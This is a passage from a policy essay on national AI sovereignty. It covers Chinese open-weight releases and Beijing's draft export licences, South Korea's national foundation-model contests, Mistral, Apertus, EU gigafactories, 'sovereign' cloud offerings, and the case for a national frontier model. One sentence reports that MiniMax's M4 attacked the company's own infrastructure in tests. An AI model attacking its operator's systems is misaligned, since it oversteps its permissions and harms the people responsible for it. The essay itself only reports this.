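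MiniMax has gone further with M4. In tests, the model broke published encryption schemes and found serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software. The company restricted some of these capabilities in the public version and will offer them separately to a few Chinese research institutions, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. Foreign institutions are apparently not eligible.

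Chinese developers are still releasing weights, however. In the same week, Alibaba released the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B, which would fit on a single H200 at one byte per weight. Beijing's draft export controls would give new open releases an automatic licence, but they would also establish that a release needs one. Catherine Thorbecke's opinion piece in The Straits Times, *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), argues that Beijing is showing it could stop the releases.

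Webster thinks officials are unlikely to do so out of fear of dissidents, because they already monitor the internet closely and few dissidents could afford the hardware. He finds it more plausible that they would act if open models became a serious cyber threat to China itself. MiniMax's tests suggest that this may happen soon, since M4 also attacked the company's own infrastructure.

In 2026, the leading American laboratories offered much less as open weights than Chinese developers did. Webster notes that American AI companies keep even their older, weaker models closed. A joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that the United States has no open-weight model that can compete with Chinese ones on price and performance. If Beijing ended open releases, other countries could not count on American companies to replace the Chinese models.

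### Independence or another kind of dependence

Supporters of open weights compare using them to owning a house instead of renting it. In the World Economic Forum article, Hrant Kostanyan argues that organisations with the weights can protect their data, check safety claims and avoid depending on one supplier. The House committee describes downloads of Chinese models as a deliberate strategy by China to make other countries dependent on it. It compares the models to Huawei telecoms equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked, and which the United States later spent billions of dollars removing.

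The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. A phone network needs spare parts and updates from the manufacturer, while a downloaded model will run unchanged for as long as the hardware lasts. The model is also easier to replace than thousands of antennas. But a ministry can come to depend on one family of models if its staff have trained them further and built software around them. Chinese companies can then sell the ministry cloud services or hosted versions of the models.

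The main remaining dependence is on new releases, and losing those does damage slowly. If a foreign company withdraws its hosted model and a department loses £200,000 a week as a result, the loss over two years is £20.8 million. If the department has the weights and only new releases stop, it loses nothing in the first week. If its ageing model then costs it steadily more in missed savings, reaching £200,000 a week after two years, the total loss is half as much, £10.4 million, and the department has had two years to find a replacement.

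This advantage is greatest for work that an old model does well enough. A model that sorts benefit applications may be just as useful in 2030, but one that defends a power grid against hackers may be nearly useless by then because the attackers will have newer models. A government that uses open weights might therefore be fairly independent in one ministry and still very dependent in another.

Most of those who argue about open weights have something to gain. Kostanyan works for Reflection, an American developer of open-weight models, and his article recommends that countries invest in open models of their own. Microsoft, whose website carries a July 2026 open letter in favour of open weights, sells the cloud computing that many users would need to run such models. The House committee wants to "Build the American Alternative", which would benefit American companies. A ministry in a third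 country has less reason to care whether American or Chinese companies win that market, because it would have to wait for the next release of an American open-weight model much as it would for a Chinese one.

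## What other countries do about dependence

A government that runs a foreign open-weight model in its own data centre still depends on a foreign company to release the next one. A few governments are trying to end this dependence by developing their own models. Many more are building data centres, buying products that suppliers label "sovereign", or looking for allies.

*What I Heard in Delhi About Sovereign AI*, by consensusdrift, counts about 130 government-backed sovereign AI projects outside the United States and China, in more than 50 countries, up from roughly 50 projects in 2024. The total depends on what counts as sovereign, and the same writer notes in a Lawfare essay that the term has no single agreed definition. A broad definition would be a state's ability to obtain, run, inspect, change and govern the AI systems it relies on. None of the four main strategies gives a state all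 of these abilities.

| Strategy | Example of the cost | Control it buys | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a national model | 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) for South Korea's next project | Weights, training data and the ability to make a successor | Good open-weight models, far behind the best American ones |
| Build computing capacity | About €30 billion for seven EU sites | Who may use the machines, and for what | Chips at Korean cloud companies, plans in the EU |
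| Buy "sovereign" products | More than an ordinary cloud service | Where the data stays, who runs the servers and sometimes whose law applies | Products on sale in dozens of countries |
| Cooperate or hedge | Little money but a lot of negotiation | Alternatives and bargaining power | Mostly proposals |

### South Korea's national models

South Korea launched its national foundation model project in June 2025. The target was at least 95% of the performance of the leading frontier models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). The Ministry of Science and ICT chose five teams, gave them access to Nvidia chips and planned to eliminate some teams after each round of tests.

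In January 2026 South Korea eliminated two teams, led by Naver Cloud and NC AI, from its national AI foundation model project (The Korea Times, *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*). Naver's elimination surprised the industry. Asia Business Daily's *Naver Shocked by Elimination from National AI Project* reports that Naver's model used weights and a vision encoder, the part that turns images into vectors, from a Chinese model. It says the ministry decided that this did not count as independent. Digital Today's *'From scratch' debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project* describes training "from scratch", meaning from random starting weights, as the deciding factor.

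Requiring a team to train its model from scratch is a strict test but not a very good measure of control, because a team can use another developer's encoder indefinitely under a permissive licence. Training from scratch does show that a team could make the next version if foreign releases stopped. But even a team that passes the test depends on Nvidia for chips, and an American export order could stop new deliveries.

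A start-up called Motif Technologies took one of the vacant places. By the end of July all four remaining teams had published weights for the second round. 서 (2026), in *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교*, compares their sizes and licences, and Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, gives their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index:

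| Model | Developer | Parameters | Used per token | Index score | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG AI Research | 750 billion | 37 billion | 31 | Free |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | 688 billion | 33 billion | 35 | Free |
| Motif 3 | Motif Technologies | 314 billion | 13 billion | 47 | Only with written permission |
| Solar Open2 | Upstage | 250 billion | 15 billion | 37 | Free, but derived models must carry the Solar name |

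The largest model scored lowest and Motif's, less than half its size, scored highest, so parameter count is a poor measure of how well a national programme is doing.

Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world and was the best model from outside the United States and China, the ministry said in August. It was still well short of the 95% target. GPT-5.5 had scored 60 on the index in April, so 95% of the leader's score was at least 57. Motif 3 had at most 78% of the leader's score, and the other three had between 52% and 62%. (MiniMax-M4 also scored 47 in December, but on the new and much harder version of the index.)

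The ministry then eliminated Motif. The index counted for only 25 points out of 100 and a Korean benchmark for 15, while experts and users awarded the other 60. Second Vice Science Minister Ryu Je-myung said that Motif had outstanding technology but did somewhat worse on usability (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI model project*). Motif objected and asked for its detailed scores.

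Whether this was a mistake depends on what the national model is for. If it is meant as insurance against losing access to American models, keeping the strongest model seems the obvious choice. If it is meant to get companies and ministries to use Korean AI, SK Telecom has the advantage of large commercial deployments. The ministry's scoring favoured the second purpose, although its 95% target had suggested the first.

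The three remaining teams each get about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips for six months. An official quoted in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"* (안, 2026) valued this support at 40 billion won per team, or 120 billion won ($89 million) in total. Anthropic spends more than that total on computing in a day.

The teams have made fast progress with that money. In November LG presented K-EXAONE 2.5, which it had trained further for eight weeks. *LG AI연구원, 'K-엑사원 2.5' 무료 개방⋯8주 만에 성능 70% 향상* (황, 2026) reports LG's own results. The model scored 74.6 on a test of office automation, against 74.9 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 71.6 for GLM-5.3. On a software engineering test it scored 59.2, against 58.4 for the DeepSeek model.

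Those two Chinese models were the best with downloadable weights in late October. If LG's tests are a fair guide, South Korea has about caught up with the best models anyone can download for free, which score roughly half as much as Claude Fable 5.2 on the new Intelligence Index. The tests may well not be a fair guide, because LG ran them itself on public data. A ministry choosing a model today would gain little from the Korean one, except in Korean-language work. But if Chinese companies stopped releasing weights, South Korea would benefit from having people who know how to train a successor.

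### A second, larger project

Korean officials concluded in 2026 that their original target was getting further out of reach, especially after Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos in April. They now plan a separate frontier project, starting in March 2027. Under the plan described in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026), the state would invest 4.7 trillion won as a shareholder and companies would match the money. About 3.9 trillion won would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips, and 800 billion won would buy training data. On 2 December parliament passed a budget with 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and researchers, according to *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (김, 2026).

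The state's share is about what Anthropic spends on computing in a month. Even if each of the 10,000 new chips did the work of ten H100s, together they would provide 0.6% of the world's AI computing power. The data budget should buy about a trillion tokens of high-quality text at 0.8 won each. DeepSeek-V3 trained on almost 15 times as many, so the purchase can supply only the most valuable part of a large model's training data.

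The officials want a model that can compete with the leading Chinese open ones, a more modest goal than the word "frontier" suggests. That may be achievable, but *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes two academics with doubts. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University said that the first project was also meant to produce a frontier model, and that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public bodies to switch to the stronger model if the new project succeeds, leaving the first project with little purpose.

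A national model also needs users. 서 (2026) reports in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* that the 2027 budget plan includes 250 billion won for "AI for everyone", a set of chatbots and agents that run on Korean models. Officials expect it to serve ten million people a day, which works out at 25,000 won ($19) a year for each daily user. ChatGPT also has a free version, so the programme will show whether Koreans want a domestic chatbot when they have a choice. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, told 김 that the state should instead buy commercial Korean services and be their first customer, because start-ups need a record of sales to win other clients.

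### Mistral and Apertus

France's leading developer is Mistral, a private company founded in 2023. It raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, most of it from ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines. In December 2025 Mistral released Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters and uses 41 billion of them for each token. It trained the model from scratch on 3,000 H200 chips and published the weights under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence.

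This is similar in scale to the Korean models, and Mistral's performance is also comparable. In December 2026 its best model was at least 14 points behind the leader on the Intelligence Index. But France got a capable supplier under its own jurisdiction mainly with private money, and its armed forces ministry agreed in early 2026 to use Mistral's models on French infrastructure. The state has less control over Mistral than it would over a public laboratory. Mistral's investors include Nvidia and American venture funds, and the company has to operate where its customers are.

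Switzerland's Apertus is a public project. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it from scratch on about 15 trillion tokens. The usual approximation gives

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

for the larger version. On chips like the H100, running at 30% of their peak speed, that is nearly six million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour, the final training run would have cost about $17 million, without salaries or earlier experiments.

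Apertus used nearly twice as much training compute as DeepSeek-V3 but is a much weaker model. Its developers compared it mainly with other fully open models. It is not among the notable models of 2025, which include none from Switzerland. In return for their money, the Swiss got a model they can inspect. The developers published the training data and code along with the weights, and excluded websites from the data if their owners had opted out. A Swiss regulator can therefore check what went into the model, which it can't do with DeepSeek's models, Mistral's or any leading American one. This may matter more than a higher benchmark score to a public body that has to explain its decisions in court.

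### Public computing capacity

Ursula von der Leyen said in November 2026 that Europe plans seven AI gigafactories, very large computing centres for training and running models, at a cost of about €30 billion (Xinhua, *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*). In September 2025 the plan was for five sites at €20 billion, according to Brookings' *Making the case for a third AI technology stack* (2025). The cost per site has risen only slightly, so most of the extra money is for the two additional sites.

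The whole programme would cost about a tenth of the $320 billion that five American technology companies planned to invest in AI in 2025. The European Commission originally planned around 100,000 advanced chips per site. If each chip were as powerful as three H100s, seven sites would have 12% of the world's current AI computing power. If the world total kept growing at its recent rate, the same chips would make up only about 1% of it two years later.

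Public computing capacity lets a government decide who uses the machines. The government can reserve time for universities or small companies that could not outbid a large laboratory, and an American cloud company can't cut them off. It still does not control the supply of chips. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford HAI brief by Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), describes how American export controls on Nvidia chips delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

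A common objection is that companies will train models on public machines and then serve them from American clouds. Mistral did something like this. It thanked the operators of Leonardo, a publicly funded supercomputer in Italy, for helping with its first model in 2023. Five months later it launched its flagship, Mistral Large, on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft took a small stake in the company.

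Mistral had ordinary commercial reasons for this. A model is trained once, and this can be done anywhere with enough chips. But it answers requests all day, preferably close to customers' data and software, much of which is already in American clouds. Brookings reports that 74% of EU member states rely at least partly on American cloud providers and only 14% use European ones. Gaia-X, an earlier attempt at a European alternative, had little effect.

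The objection is strongest for models whose weights are secret, because customers have to use whichever cloud the developer chooses. If the weights are public, a European company can run the model on European servers even if the developer prefers Microsoft's. The EU could answer much of the objection by asking companies that use the gigafactories to publish their models' weights or offer the models on at least one European cloud.

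South Korea's government is spending 1.46 trillion won (about $1.1 billion) on 13,000 chips and placing them with three domestic cloud companies, Naver, NHN and Kakao, according to the OECD's entry for the *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026). These companies can also serve the finished models. The EU has fewer cloud companies large enough to do this.

### "Sovereign" products from foreign suppliers

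Governments can buy products sold as "sovereign" instead of building their own. CIO Dive cites a forecast by the research company Gartner that world spending on sovereign cloud services would grow 35.6% in 2026. Meinhardt and colleagues reviewed the sovereign products sold by Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and smaller companies. They found that these products increase customers' control over data and operations, but usually "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence on the seller. The claim to sovereignty is mostly about where the system runs and which country's law applies, and much less about who made its parts.

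Nvidia sells complete data centres, which it calls AI factories, often to national telecoms companies. Meinhardt and colleagues found AI factories in 25 countries, including Ecuador, Armenia and Vietnam. Nvidia reportedly gets about $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue, from sovereign AI. The buyer has a lot of control for this market, because it owns the machines and can run any model on them, but switching to another chipmaker later would mean rewriting much of the software.

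Cloud companies offer services with varying degrees of independence from the United States. In the least independent version, the American company still owns and runs the servers but promises to process data locally, and may let customers hold the encryption keys. Microsoft and Amazon have also promised to fight any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues see this as an implicit admission that such an order could apply to them.

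In France, local companies run servers that use American technology. The defence company Thales owns most of S3NS, which uses Google's cloud software, and two French firms run Bleu, which uses Microsoft's. This arrangement is meant to put the data out of reach of the CLOUD Act. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud has separate infrastructure and staff who live in the EU, but Amazon still owns it, so it offers weaker legal protection.

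The most separate version is a cloud inside the customer's own facility with no connection to the supplier, and sometimes none to the internet. The buyers are mostly armed forces and intelligence agencies. Meinhardt and colleagues mention doubts about how complete even this separation is.

OpenAI sells access to its models with local hosting and adaptation. Its OpenAI for Countries programme had 18 initiatives by June 2026. Partner governments can't inspect or retrain the underlying models, and they depend on OpenAI's plans as well as the US government's. In 2026, OpenAI shelved its data centre project in Britain, which the British government had counted on.

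Local storage and European staff would not have kept Fable 5 running when it was withdrawn in June, because Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter restricted the model itself. S3NS would have faced the same problem as any other foreign company that wanted to offer the model. A copy already installed on a disconnected server would probably have kept working, but its owner might have needed an American licence for the next update. An Nvidia data centre running a downloaded open-weight model would not have been affected.

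Smaller local suppliers reduce dependence less than their marketing implies, since nearly all of them use Nvidia's chips and many adapt foreign models. Meinhardt and colleagues say in their brief that localisation still relies heavily on American open-weight models, but in the Hugging Face figures most new fine-tuned models had a Chinese base. The discrepancy may arise because companies that sell to governments avoid Chinese models for political reasons, or because the brief describes an earlier situation.

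Stanford HAI's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* recommends accepting some dependence on American suppliers while using open-source models to reduce it. In the brief, James Landay, one of its four authors, says the challenge is "calibrating interdependence". Landay is a consultant to Google, and Stanford HAI has received money from Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon. The funding doesn't seem to have softened the brief's criticism of those companies, though the recommendation is more convenient for them.

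### Joint action and hedging

Most of the 130 or so sovereign AI projects belong to single countries, which have to compete with one another for chips and researchers. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities alone, but that together they can preserve "meaningful technological agency".

A year earlier Brookings proposed that Europe lead a "third AI technology stack", covering everything from minerals and chips to cloud services and models. The suggested partners include Canada, India, Japan, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Each would concentrate on its strengths, such as chips in South Korea and research in the United Kingdom. Brookings considers full self-sufficiency unrealistic for any country, including the United States.

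The coalition itself is the weak point. Brookings does not really explain why countries should align with Europe when the United States and China have more to offer. It also notes that in 2000 the EU promised to raise research spending from 2% of GDP to 3% by 2010, but spending had reached only 2.1% twenty-five years later. Supporters of a European stack want €300 billion over ten years. That is €30 billion a year, or about three times Anthropic's computing budget for a single quarter.

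The Canadian developer Cohere agreed in 2026 to take over Aleph Alpha, the German company whose Luminous model appeared in the LEAM study behind Draghi's 73% figure. The combined company has a larger home market, but Germany has lost its best-known independent developer to a foreign owner. Joint action will often involve giving up some national control in return for a larger market, which a government that wants control for itself may find hard to accept.

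The Tony Blair Institute, which advises governments, argues in *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* that sovereignty means leverage and choice. It says a state should control a few things that others need and keep several suppliers for the rest. The institute's largest donor is the foundation of Larry Ellison, co-founder of the American cloud company Oracle. Ellison has given or pledged the institute more than $300 million, and Oracle would benefit if governments bought services instead of building them. Brookings, which reaches a similar conclusion, receives donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

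The June order is the best available test of this argument. The Netherlands has as much leverage as any small country could, because every leading chipmaker needs ASML's machines, but Dutch customers lost Fable 5 on the same day as everyone else. Threatening to stop exports of lithography machines over a 19-day suspension would have been absurd, and there is no sign that anyone considered it. Such leverage might deter a long, deliberate cut-off, but a second supplier is more useful against a short one or one aimed at somebody else.

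### Does a state need its own frontier model?

Draghi feared total dependence on foreign models, and South Korea's government has concluded that it needs its own frontier model. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon said the new project was needed partly to respond to cybersecurity threats. On this view, a state that can't make the most capable AI will eventually lose control of its economy and defence, because every company and army will depend on that AI.

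Bruegel, an economics think tank in Brussels, and interface, a technology policy think tank in Berlin, are among those who think adoption and specialised models matter more than building frontier models. In this view, a country gets richer by using AI well, wherever the model comes from. Few users need the very best model, and a small model trained on the right data can beat a general one at a particular task.

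The second view fits the evidence better for most of the economy. The German companies in the LEAM study did not want to build models, and most users of Fable 5 could manage with an older model in June. Prices are falling so fast that a company can get today's best performance for a fraction of the price by waiting a year. A national model that scored half as high as the leading one would not change these conditions.

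The exceptions are uses where someone else can do harm with a better model. A bank that sorts invoices with last year's model loses a little efficiency, but if it also defends its network with that model, it may lose control of the network to criminals using this year's. American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, so for a few days some American defenders had a tool that foreign defenders lacked.

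| Use | Need for the newest model | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting applications, searching records, routine translation | Low | An old model is good enough, and a fixed version gives consistent results |
| Public services in a small language | Low | Local text and speech data matter more |
| Checking draft laws and reports | Low to moderate | A better model finds more errors, but people review the result |
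| Large software projects and scientific research | High | The gap between models is widest on long, difficult tasks |
| Finding flaws in banks, power grids and government systems | Very high | Attackers may have the newest model |
| Military planning and intelligence | Varies | An opponent may have a better model, but losing access during a war could be worse |

Cyber defence is the best argument for a national frontier model, but South Korea is also testing a specialised model as an alternative. In September it chose a consortium led by Naver Cloud, which had lost its place in the main project, to develop one for cybersecurity. The consortium's 32 members include the company that runs the country's nuclear power stations. They will get up to 256 B200 chips for ten months and plan to use 830 terabytes of data, partly from operators of critical infrastructure (The Korea Times (2026)).

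Renting those chips would cost about 17 billion won, or $13 million, at the rate implied by the official estimate for the main project. The planned frontier project costs about 275 times as much. There are no results yet for the specialised model, but it may well become better than foreign models at recognising an attack on a Korean power station, since no foreign company has the data. It seems less likely to match the newest general models at finding unknown flaws in widely used software, which depends more on general coding ability.

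The first side's remedy also has a problem. If only a frontier model protects a country from losing control, a national model that competes with Chinese open weights does not. It helps only if the country loses American models and Chinese companies also stop releasing weights. As long as those releases continue, a country that loses American models can download a replacement of about the same quality as its national one.

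If South Korea's $3.5 billion buys a model that stays useful for two years, the insurance costs $1.75 billion a year. If the chance of losing access to both American and Chinese models is 2% a year, the project breaks even only if having its own model would save the country $87.5 billion during a year-long cut-off, nearly 5% of its GDP. If the chance is 10%, the required saving falls to $17.5 billion, or about 1% of GDP. This rough calculation leaves out trained researchers, exports and the state's return on its shares, all of which would lower the required saving.

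Nobody knows how likely the United States or China is to cut off other countries' access to its models, and most of the practical disagreement between the two sides of the debate over dependence probably comes down to that probability. Before 2026, a very low estimate would have been reasonable. Then, within five months, Washington withdrew two models worldwide and Beijing drafted licences for new open releases. An estimate of 10% no longer looks absurd, although neither government has cut off access for long.

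Insurance of this kind doesn't help much with uses that need the newest model, because the replacement would be too weak. Governments outside the United States can get the strongest models only by agreement with American companies, and those agreements can fail when the US government objects.
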